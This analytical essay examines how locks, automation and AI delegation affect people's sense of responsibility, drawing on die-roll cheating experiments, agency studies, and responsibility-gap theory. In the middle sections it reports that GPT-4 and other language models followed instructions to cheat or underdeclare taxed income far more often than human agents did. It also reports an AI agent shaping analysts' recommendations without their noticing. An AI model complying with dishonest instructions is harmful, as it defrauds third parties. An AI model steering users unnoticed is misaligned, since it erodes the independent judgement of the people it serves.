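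Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the decision open or require a minimum number of points. In the version with a minimum of 10, agents gave an average of 23 points to principals who left the decision open and 17.5 to those who imposed the minimum. The requirement stopped selfish agents from giving less than 10, but it also led many others to give less than they would have without it, and the second effect was larger.

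The agents seem to have reacted more to the principal's distrust than to the limit itself. In another version of the experiment, the rules rather than the principal set the minimum of 10, and agents gave more than they did to principals who had chosen to control them.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants, using minimums of 5 and 10. They largely confirmed that control makes some people less generous, but the loss was usually smaller than the gain from the minimum. In a further experiment, they paid 228 people a flat fee, so that generosity cost them nothing, and the loss outweighed the gain. People may therefore show more resentment of control when their response doesn't affect their pay, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask how they would react to a lock. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020)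 add that results have differed between countries, and suggest that institutions may affect how people respond to control.

### From fines and distrust to locks

The Haifa result applies only indirectly to locks. People who can pay a fine and carry on can come to see the wrong as something for sale. A driver whose car won't go above 50 cannot buy the right to do 70, and has no price to compare with the time she would save. So the idea that a fine becomes a price gives no particular reason to expect a speed cap to weaken her sense of duty. It applies better to insurance that charges drivers more for speeding.

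The explanation based on information could also apply to locks. If a shop locks its doors until customers have paid, people may infer that anything the doors allow is acceptable. A driver might similarly assume that any speed her car permits is safe, even in fog. She would still have a sense of duty, but would have let the device define that duty. Kerr's concern about practical wisdom seems closer to this possibility than to a general loss of conscience. Neither the interlock studies nor the British speed trials measured whether this happens.

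Falk and Kosfeld's minimum is closer to a lock, because agents could not give less. It reduced their generosity beyond the minimum, so researchers looking for a similar effect in speed-capped cars should measure how drivers treat cyclists and pedestrians, since the cap already controls their speed. But the experiment was short, involved strangers exchanging points, and did not test how agents behaved after a principal lifted the requirement. It therefore provides evidence about how people respond to being controlled, but hardly any evidence about how their characters develop.

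If distrust causes the loss of goodwill, a restriction should also do more damage when it singles someone out. A court that orders a speed limiter for one driver has judged him untrustworthy, while installing one in every new car implies no judgment of any particular driver. Similarly, an employer who locks one cleaner out of the storeroom should expect more resentment than one who has the whole staff use the same badge reader.

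## Whether letting systems decide weakens users' sense of responsibility

A speed cap stops a driver from going faster, but many systems act on their user's behalf. A self-driving car chooses when to overtake, and a pricing program can recommend rents to a landlord. A landlord who relies on such a program can still wrong her tenants, but she may feel less responsible than if she had worked out every rent herself. Psychologists and philosophers have suggested four ways this could happen, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

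The landlord might blame the program. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for harm they do. One way is to displace responsibility onto someone else, as a soldier does when he says he was only following orders. Users of a system would be displacing responsibility if they blamed themselves less for a harm than people who caused the same harm by hand, and behaved worse as a result.

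She might instead accept that the rents are her decision but not feel that she caused them. Psychologists call the feeling she lacks the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. A person can have agency without feeling it strongly. To show that letting systems decide weakens responsibility in this way, researchers would need to show that the feeling weakens as a system takes over more of a task, and that people then care less about the result.

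Users can also avoid feeling responsible by giving vague instructions. A landlord who tells a rent-setting program to maximise her income does not have to ask it to coordinate rents with her competitors, even if she suspects that it will. Researchers can test for this by comparing people who must explicitly request a wrong act with people who can get the same act done through an open-ended instruction.

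After ten years with the program, she might also lose the ability to judge what a fair rent is or notice that a tenant is struggling. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this kind of loss "moral deskilling". Because it would take time, evidence of it would have to come from long-term users who then had to judge without the system.

### Reporting a die roll through a machine

The effect of vague instructions has received the most thorough test. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard game in which people see a die roll and report the number. They earn one cent for each point they report, so they gain by reporting a higher number than they saw. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny,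 but earlier research found that cheating in this game predicts fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive selling.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. In the other three, a simple program made the reports, and participants instructed it in different ways:

- With explicit rules, they stated which number the program should report for each face of the die.
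- With example data, they chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. The reports in one set were always accurate, in another sometimes too high, and in the third always six.
- With a goal, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

These participants had to use the program. In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a program could report for themselves instead, and about half did.

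| How participants made their reports | Honest participants | 95 per cent confidence interval, delegation imposed | 95 per cent confidence interval, delegation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Through example data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Through a goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

(The people in the top row had no program in either experiment.)

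The results were nearly the same whether people had to delegate or chose to. When given the choice, about half chose the program regardless of how they had to instruct it, although the researchers had expected more to choose it when the instructions could be vague. Participants apparently took advantage of vague instructions when they were available, but didn't choose to delegate just to be able to use them.

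Part of the drop to 15 per cent may come from how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so if people had turned it at random, about 14 per cent would have been counted as honest. Their choices weren't random, however, since between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this group cheated as much as they could, compared with the one in six expected by chance, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

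### What vagueness does not explain

Honesty also fell from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. These participants had to enter every false number themselves, so they could not use vague instructions as an excuse. They may have shifted some of the blame to the program or felt less that they were the ones lying.

Another, simpler explanation is that people reporting by hand had to enter a false number eight times to get the full 60 cents, with the true one on the screen, while people writing rules gave all their instructions at once. A driver using Tesla's speed offset does much the same.

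The 95 per cent figure is unusually high. In most experiments of this kind, between 40 and nearly 70 per cent of people are fully honest, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). Köbis and colleagues showed the die on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest than a roll nobody else can see. Even the participants who wrote rules were more honest than people in many experiments without a machine. The size of the drop in honesty probably depends on how exposed people feel when they lie in person.

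Köbis and colleagues connect their results with theories of moral disengagement, but when they asked participants about their moral emotions, they found no clear pattern. The experiments therefore show that people request more dishonesty through some interfaces than they commit themselves, but not that those people felt less guilty or blamed the machine.

### Asking a person instead

People delegated dishonest work to each other long before computers existed. To find out whether machines make a difference, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for the die-roll game, both for a human agent and for a language model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same proportion as with explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other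 people to.

In another version, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, which were taxed at 35 per cent, with the tax going to the Red Cross. On average they wanted a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and a machine to declare 82.9 per cent. The difference was statistically significant but small, although two percentage points would add up to a great deal of money for a national tax authority.

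These comparisons suggest that the change has more to do with delegating than with machines. In an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber that supports this, participants could choose a person to decide how much of their money to give away, and they tended to choose whoever would give least. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, which describes that experiment, found that delegation can also improve conduct. In its game, a group has to contribute enough to avert a loss that would affect every member, and handing the decisions to artificial agents encouraged cooperation. Committing in advance may help people resist the temptation to let others pay, just as it helps people who want to cheat but would rather not lie eight times.

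Human agents were much less likely than machine agents to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. In the die-roll game, 42 per cent of human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent for the language model GPT-4. In the tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The human agents who refused gave up a bonus. Three other models also usually complied. Companies have since replaced all four models, and newer ones may behave differently.

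An agent's refusal could affect the sense of responsibility of the person who gave the order, but only indirectly. A clerk who won't falsify a tax return forces his employer to hear that the request was wrong and to decide whether to insist. An employer using a program that simply complies never has to do either.

### Follow-ups on delegation and advice

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, models people who choose AI agents to act for them. It keeps each person's moral preferences fixed and lets the technology change only which actions are available. People's conduct can then change although they care about the same things as before, so a change in conduct in these experiments doesn't necessarily show that participants' moral preferences changed. The dial in the die-roll game may have worked in a similar way, by offering participants a slightly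 dishonest setting whose details they didn't have to choose.

Systems can also advise people who then act for themselves. In a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues, advice that encouraged dishonesty increased it by about 15 per cent, and telling participants whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no difference. If people cheated mainly because they could blame a machine, knowing that the advice came from one should have mattered. *Replication Report* confirmed the main results by repeating the analysis on the original data, which rules out calculation errors but not a chance result from the original sample.

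### The feeling of having caused something

Researchers measure the sense of agency by asking people how much they caused an event, or how much time passed between their action and its effect. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they acted deliberately, an effect called intentional binding. Researchers therefore take longer estimates as a sign of feeling less in control.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, monitored an aircraft and changed its heading when another plane got in the way. At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third,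 it also set the heading, so the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the participant just watched.

With each step up in automation, participants estimated a longer interval between the command and the message that the danger had passed. They also gave lower ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. Their sense of agency fell as the computer took over the steps before the button press, even though they pressed the same button at three of the four levels. This suggests that a "confirm" button does little to preserve the feeling of having made a decision.

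However, participants had good reason to give lower ratings, because they were doing less. A person who says she hardly caused a manoeuvre that a computer chose and set is correct, and is not necessarily avoiding a duty. The experiment was also small, with nine trials at each level, and nobody's safety depended on the result.

Newer experiments separate the immediate feeling of agency from the considered judgement of it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had 50 people play a simple online game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. In one condition, players pressed an arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction and the ghost moved that way. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random.

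The time estimates suggested that players felt they had caused the voice but not the ghost's movement, whichever key they had pressed. But when asked directly, players who had chosen the direction and won points mostly said they had caused the movement, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly said they hadn't. Their judgements were sensible even though they lacked the immediate feeling of having caused the movement. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with pairs of people, the person giving the signal had a sense of agency over the other's action but not over its outcome.

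Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility cannot rely on instinct and should build in moments that make users stop and think. This seems right for a landlord approving two hundred rents at once. She may never feel that she is raising anybody's rent, but if the program asked her about a particular tenant, she could still recognise the increase as her decision.

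The measure is open to question. Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025), in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, call it "widely used, though debated". They found that under some conditions binding weakened as people learned when to act, although learning a task hardly makes anyone less responsible for doing it. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, binding matched the sense of agency when two people worked together but not when a person worked with a computer. Changes in estimated time may therefore be particularly hard to interpret when people work with computers.

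The sense of agency may still matter in practice. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* connects it with feelings of responsibility and regret, and discusses the proposal that operators who lose it are slower to take back control when the equipment fails. The paper mentions the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as a case where the crew may have been unable to work out what was happening and take over. Even a pilot who feels entirely responsible for the passengers could fail in this way for lack of recent practice or information.

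*Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (Fu, Antone and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 462 people who wrote with an AI assistant. Employed participants relied on the assistant more and moved towards the belief that they control what happens to them, while unemployed participants tended to feel less control. The result for employed participants suggests that handing over part of a task does not by itself make people feel powerless.

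### Analysts who claimed the machine's decisions as their own

Displacing blame would lead users to exaggerate the system's part in a decision, but they can also exaggerate their own part. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions. The company's researchers tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts, who used an agent to study data on a policy and then recommended extending or ending it.

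Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that analysts faced four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option an agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who didn't know about the coin, followed the agent's preference 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

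Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

These analysts didn't shift responsibility to the agent, but nothing had gone wrong and nobody was accusing them of anything. People who take credit for a sound analysis might still blame the agent if the policy later hurt someone, so a proper test of blame would need a bad outcome. The trial does show that people can sincerely accept responsibility for a decision that a coin flip largely settled.

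In *New open-access article*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2026) offers a way to tell when this becomes a moral failure. He classifies uses of language models by how much judgement the user hands over and how much control she keeps over the knowledge behind the decision. Delegation risks becoming what he calls "moral abdication" unless the user can judge independently and justify the decision. His examples are automated grading in schools and the termination of contracts by public authorities. On this account, a teacher who signs every grade but could not explain any of them has gone too far, however responsible she feels. The analysts are a borderline case because they could give reasons, though most of those reasons were the agent's.

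### Moral skill and habit

Vallor's idea of moral deskilling resembles Kerr's Aristotelian worry about digital locks. A lock takes away moral practice by blocking the wrong choice, and a system that acts for its user does so by making the choice itself. Vallor has written about robots that care for the elderly, which could spare families a burden but also deprive them of the experience that teaches people to care for one another.

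In *Habitual Ethics?*, the legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix (2022) explains how such a loss might happen through habit. She rejects the common view that habit is the opposite of moral thought. People rely on habits to play the piano or treat others considerately, and could not deliberate about everything they do. She thinks the danger begins when habits become so rigid that a person can no longer adjust them when circumstances change or question what everyone around her does. She compares the capacity for ethical agency to a muscle that goes limp without exercise.

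Delacroix illustrates this with an imaginary woman whose online acquaintance has been burgled. A social media platform detects that crime stories hold her attention and shows her more of them. She buys a burglar alarm, makes friends with other worried people and begins to campaign for random identity checks in the streets. When a watchdog finds the alarm advertisements manipulative and she is offered a refund, she has no regrets. Delacroix thinks the larger problem is that the woman's surroundings now give her few reasons to reconsider, and that asking whether she was manipulated misses this.

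Delacroix thinks law carries the same risk, because it also simplifies people's practical reasoning and can make them "sheep-like". She quotes Wilhelm von Humboldt, who feared that a citizen often led by the state "fancies himself released from an anxiety which he sees transferred to other hands". This complicates Brownsword's contrast between rules and technological management. A driver who obeys every sign without thinking gets little practice in moral reasoning either, although she can still stop and question the rule.

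There is much less evidence that letting systems decide weakens users' sense of responsibility than that systems influence people while they are using them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could leave unanswered, choosing ones on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident.

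Moral judgement, like answering quizzes, involves knowing when one does not know enough. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less and admitted ignorance more often, though they still admitted it much less often than people without AI. People would not regain a lost skill as soon as they were offered money, so at least part of the AI's effect was on how they used an ability they still had.

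In another experiment, reported in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked to a language model built around duties and rules became more inclined to base moral judgments on them, and less on overall consequences. People who talked to a model built around consequences became more inclined to judge by those. The shifts were fairly large, at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 of a standard deviation compared with a control group. This is evidence of influence and not of deskilling, because someone whose opinion changes in a conversation may be reasoning as well as ever.

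To detect deskilling, researchers would have to spend several years following people such as teachers who use automated grading, then compare their unaided judgements with those of colleagues who never used it. The alcohol interlock studies made a similar comparison and found no lasting difference, but an interlock only tests a driver's breath and doesn't make moral judgements for her. It is also unclear how many people have handed over such judgements. *The social consequences of AI delegation* describes a growing number of people who consult AI about health, law and personal matters, but calls the evidence for actual delegation "uneven".

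### Duties that remain with the user

Someone who hands over a task may still have a duty to choose the system carefully and supervise it. The landlord no longer calculates rents, but she still decides which program to use, what information to enter and whether to accept the results. Her obligation has changed from setting a fair rent to making sure that the program sets one. Hospital managers are likewise accountable for wards where they never treat a patient, and we don't usually conclude that they have lost their sense of responsibility.

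This reply is more accurate about what users ought to do than about what they manage to do. The analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study were experts working on a single problem, and they still adopted the agent's preference in most cases. A landlord with two hundred flats has less time and probably less knowledge. Supervision is more realistic if she has to check only a few unusual decisions, or if the program shows her arguments for a different rent as well as for the one it recommends.

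Delegation can also free attention for more important duties. If software checks a nurse's dosage calculations, she may have more time to notice that a patient is frightened. Vallor herself allows for moral "upskilling", and Delacroix's pianist can attend to the music only because she moves her fingers by habit. Whether people use the freed attention this way depends partly on their employers, since a hospital could respond to the software by giving each nurse more patients. The experiments on delegation did not measure what people did with the time they saved.

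The appeal of a vague instruction is evidence that people still have a sense of obligation and would rather not be confronted with it. When they reported for themselves, 95 per cent of people were honest, and someone who no longer believed lying was wrong would have no use for a dial that let her avoid saying what she wanted. Cheating in a laboratory game does not show that people have forgotten their obligations, since lying about the die could gain them at most 25 cents and the money came only from a research budget.

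Participants' later preferences suggest the same thing. After doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74 per cent said they would rather do it themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it.

However, a landlord's conscience does little for a tenant if the program never gives the landlord reason to think about whether an action is right. Köbis and colleagues recommend that people should always be able to do a task themselves, and that designers should avoid interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how a machine would carry out an instruction. They mention a rental program marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The American government accused its maker of unlawful price-fixing. Such a program could be required to ask each landlord for permission to use competitors'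 private data, and to do nothing until the landlord answers.

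## Who answers when a design decides

A tenant can fairly ask a landlord to justify a rent increase, even if the landlord approved two hundred rents at once and does not feel that she raised anyone's. Whether others may hold her answerable depends more on what she did and could have known than on how she feels about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have had some control over the outcome, been able to consider what her action might lead to, and acted freely. Frankfurt's story of the woman with the wallet casts doubt on some versions of the third condition, so control and knowledge matter most here.

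Computers in everyday objects can divide control and knowledge between people who never meet. Suppose a woman goes away for a winter weekend while her elderly father is staying in her flat. Her heating turns itself off when its sensors detect no movement for several hours. Her father is in bed with flu, hardly moves, and becomes dangerously cold. She knows he is there but not how the heating works, and the engineer who wrote the shut-off rule has never heard of him. Neither knows enough to see the danger, and neither is there to turn the heating back on.

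### A vacuum, a gap and a crumple zone

In his essay on behaviour-steering technology, Brey warned of a "responsibility vacuum", in which it is fundamentally unclear who is responsible for an action and its consequences. His example is a car that takes over the brakes in a skid. After a fatal crash, people could blame the driver, the car or the company that programmed the brakes, and the driver may deny responsibility. Brey's remedy is for manufacturers and users to be clear about who answers for what before anyone uses the device. This would remove the uncertainty, but a clear arrangement can still be unfair. Under Virginia's speed-limiter programme, for example, a man clearly answers for what his sister does to the device in his car.

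In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias describes a problem that clarity would not solve. He starts from the principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through instructions that set out how the machine will behave. Even a candle has implicit instructions. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

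A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that learns by trial and error to adapt to the flow of passengers. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The operator did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible for the delay. He also thinks that society will not give up such machines, so these cases will multiply.

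Matthias's argument covers fewer devices than Brey's. It does not cover a speed cap with a fixed rule, because the cap does not learn and a programmer can inspect and correct the rule. Even for machines that do learn, Matthias infers too quickly that if nobody could predict an error, nobody is responsible for it. A man who fires a gun into a crowd is responsible for hitting someone, even though he cannot predict whom he will hit. The lift's maker could foresee that some passengers would have long waits, and could have programmed a limit on them. Matthias replies that a statistical fact, such as 97 per cent of lifts working almost perfectly, is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people are often answerable for knowingly imposing a risk. He concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings.

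Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the article. But the law can make a firm pay for harm without proof of fault, as courts did with sellers of adulterated food, so victims can be compensated even when no one can be blamed. By 2023 he was putting more weight on power than on prediction, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

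In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes people who get too much blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it, at the expense of the nearest operator.

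One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from another reading that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. Yet the managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor. Other people had designed the misleading control room.

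She finds a similar pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots wrongly pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the alarm returned. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. They gave less prominence to the fact that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet reached this plane.

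Elish argues that these operators received more blame than their control over events justified. She does not deny that they made mistakes, and some blame may have been fair. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients and newspapers blamed the computer instead of the technicians. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

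These diagnoses call for different remedies. If nobody had settled whether the heating company or its customers should protect guests who lie still, the daughter's case would involve Brey's vacuum, and a law or contract could fill it. If the heating had learned from her absences to switch off at weekends, the case might involve Matthias's gap, and a clearer contract would not identify anyone to blame. If everyone blamed a neighbour who had promised to look in on the father once a day, the neighbour would be in the crumple zone, and the remedy would be to investigate the people who designed and sold the heating as well.

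### Looking for an earlier choice

The usual reply to Matthias is that responsibility can be traced to a time when somebody had control. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he hits someone, but he chose how much to drink. Similarly, people chose to design a system, buy it, skip its maintenance or switch it on. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* applies this to learning machines. If companies release machines for which no human can fairly be held responsible, it will be because humans decided to trust the learning algorithms and to do without practices that assign responsibility.

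Tracing can also correct the misplaced blame that worries Elish. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. Yet Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car did not operate while that software was in control. Uber had also relied on a person to stay alert while doing almost nothing, a task that decades of research had shown people do badly. Tracing takes account of these earlier decisions as well as the driver's inattention.

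However, an earlier choice makes someone responsible only if they could have foreseen at the time roughly what might follow. The drunk driver could, because everyone knows what alcohol does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a harder case, in which a programmer released an experimental "worm" (a program that copies itself) on to the early internet and it spread much faster than he expected. Few people had experience of such programs then, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent, but nobody could use the same excuse today. Makers of new devices may therefore have a fair excuse for the first accident of a kind, but a much weaker one after several similar accidents.

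Tracing also works less well for people who hardly had a choice. The daughter may have chosen her heating, but a tenant usually gets whatever the landlord installed, and the father only came to stay. Buyers of new cars in the European Union cannot choose a model without speed assistance. In cases like these, the real choice lies with landlords, manufacturers and legislators rather than the user.

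The encyclopedia describes how two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, turn tracing into a requirement for designers. Organisations would have to arrange a system and the people around it so that at least one person always understands both the system and her own moral position well enough to answer for what it does. This demands more than looking for culprits after an accident. It would have ruled out the daughter's heating unless somebody had the job of considering people who lie still.

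### Designers as regulators

If a design governs what people do, its designers may have the same duties to them as other regulators. In *Ethical Dimensions of User Centric Regulation*, the legal scholar Lachlan Urquhart builds on earlier work with Tom Rodden to argue that people who design how users interact with computers "are now regulators". He relies on the legal scholar Julia Black's broad definition of regulation, which covers both the official who sets a speed limit and the engineer who sets the threshold of a speed cap.

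People expect a public regulator to publish its rules, give reasons for them and hear complaints, but designers seldom do any of this for the people whose conduct they shape. Urquhart acknowledges that designers lack legitimacy because nobody holds them to the state's standards of accountability and transparency. He thinks they can earn some by working closely with users. For example, designers of street sensors could ask residents what they would need in order to give informed consent to having their data collected.

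This would probably produce better designs, but understanding people's needs does not give designers the authority to decide for them. A company could interview a thousand drivers, learn exactly what annoys them about speed caps, and still build a cap they would have voted against. User research is better evidence that designers have met a duty of care than that they have a right to regulate.

Urquhart also admits that designers cannot foresee everything people will do with a product. The philosopher Don Ihde points out that people have used claw hammers for violence and for art. Designers also don't work alone. In a city project, for example, they answer to investors, companies and several levels of government, and may have little say over what the system is for.

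*Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012) presents a voluntary code that addresses this difficulty. More than 50 people from nine countries had by then signed its five rules, known as "the Rules". Under the Rules, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for its foreseeable effects, and share this responsibility with those who knowingly use it. Users are responsible for how they use it. Everyone involved must make a reasonable effort to consider the people and institutions around the artefact, and those who make, promote or evaluate it must not deceive users about it. The word "knowingly" matters for computers that people do not notice. If the father in the cold flat did not know that the heating had sensors, he would not be responsible under the Rules for using it.

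The remaining rule answers an objection that philosophers call the problem of many hands. When dozens of people contribute to a product, each can say that her part was small. The Therac-25 overdoses had causes that included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability. Two researchers who analysed the overdoses found it hard to blame any one person. According to the Rules, responsibility "is not a zero-sum game". A programmer's share does not shrink because more programmers join the project, and she remains answerable for whatever she could reasonably have foreseen.

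This seems right about blame. If four people carelessly leave a gate open for a bull, each is as careless as if the other three had stayed at home. But compensation must add up to a fixed sum, so the Rules cannot replace a legal method of dividing it. A firm could also keep its programmers from foreseeing much by giving each a narrow task. The computer ethicist Don Gotterbarn describes a programmer whose assignment was to move an X-ray machine up and down its pole. He did this correctly but did not consider that someone might be underneath. A technician later lowered the machine to table height while a patient was still there, and it crushed the patient. The duty to consider the surroundings applies to this programmer, and at least as much to whoever gave him the task without mentioning patients.

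### An insulin pump at home

These questions are pressing in medicine because errors can kill. In *The ethical challenges of ubiquitous healthcare*, Brown and Adams (2007) examine systems in which sensors on the body or around the home monitor patients and small devices release drugs into their blood. They ask who is to blame if such a system goes wrong, but do not say who has which duties.

Suppose a man with diabetes has a sensor under his skin that measures his blood sugar and a pump that gives him insulin. A health service bought the equipment and his doctor prescribed it. One night the sensor reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin, and he falls into a coma. If duties go to the people with the control and knowledge to carry them out, they might look like this:

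- The patient should use the equipment as he has learned to, respond to alarms if he can, and report readings that do not match how he feels.
- The doctor should judge whether the pump suits this patient, set a safe maximum dose, explain what can go wrong, and act on any data she receives.
- The maker should test the sensor, stop the pump from giving a dangerous dose on the strength of one faulty reading, design clear alarms and warn customers about faults it discovers.
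- The health service should check the evidence before buying, and pay for training, maintenance and someone to answer calls at night.

Now suppose that an alarm did sound, but the patient silenced it after eleven false alarms that week. Most people would have done the same. One operator of the Therac-25 testified that she had become used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patients' safety, and so missed one that mattered. If the maker knew about the false alarms, or the health service had ignored complaints about them, the patient's mistake follows from their failures, and an investigator who blamed only him would overlook those failures. The maker or health service would be no less answerable even if he had been somewhat careless.

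In another version, everyone has done what they should and the sensor fails in a way no reasonable test would have revealed, so nobody deserves blame. Somebody still has to pay for the man's care, find out what happened and warn other patients. The maker and the health service are best placed to do so. Matthias himself notes that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

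Software companies commonly disclaim responsibility for how well their products work. Brown and Adams doubt that such disclaimers can hold up in medicine, where patients often sue, but they also expect that demand for new devices may lead to a lower standard of liability than in other healthcare. Some leniency can be defended, since medicine already accepts that careful doctors make mistakes, and a pump that sometimes fails may be safer than a tired patient using a syringe. But if makers pay for fewer errors, patients will bear more of the cost unless a public fund or an insurer covers it.

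### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out a new division of duties for cars that drive themselves. It creates a role called the "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. Under section 47, this person generally commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. For example, if the car misreads a sign and does 50 in a 30 mph zone, the user-in-charge is not guilty of speeding.

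The duty to drive properly passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer. Every authorised vehicle must have one, named in a public register, according to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. A vehicle that needs nobody at the controls must also have a licensed operator to oversee it. Injured people have a separate route to compensation. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes that a 2018 Act had already confirmed insurers' role in paying them.

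| Duty | Who has it while the car drives itself |
|---|---|
| Keeping to speed limits, stopping at red lights and driving carefully | The authorised self-driving entity |
| Taking over in time when the car requests it | The user-in-charge, who can lose the immunity by failing to |
| Being fit to drive, and having the car insured | The user-in-charge |
| Compensating people whom the car injures | Usually the insurer, which may then try to recover the money |
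| Overseeing a car with no user-in-charge | The licensed operator |

The Act follows Brey's advice to settle responsibility in advance and takes account of the condition of knowledge. Under section 51, a person who relies on an authorisation can keep the immunity even if the government has since changed or withdrawn that authorisation. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the Act also restricts how companies may market their vehicles. These restrictions should make it harder for a company to sell a car as self-driving and then blame its owner for believing the claim.

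The authorised entity's position in criminal law differs from the driver's. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* lists sanctions such as compliance notices, orders to provide redress, fines and the loss of authorisation. Criminal liability can follow if false safety information leads to death or serious injury. A regulator can order a company to correct a fault in every car it has sold, which a court could not do by convicting one driver. But a rich company might treat the fines as a business expense.

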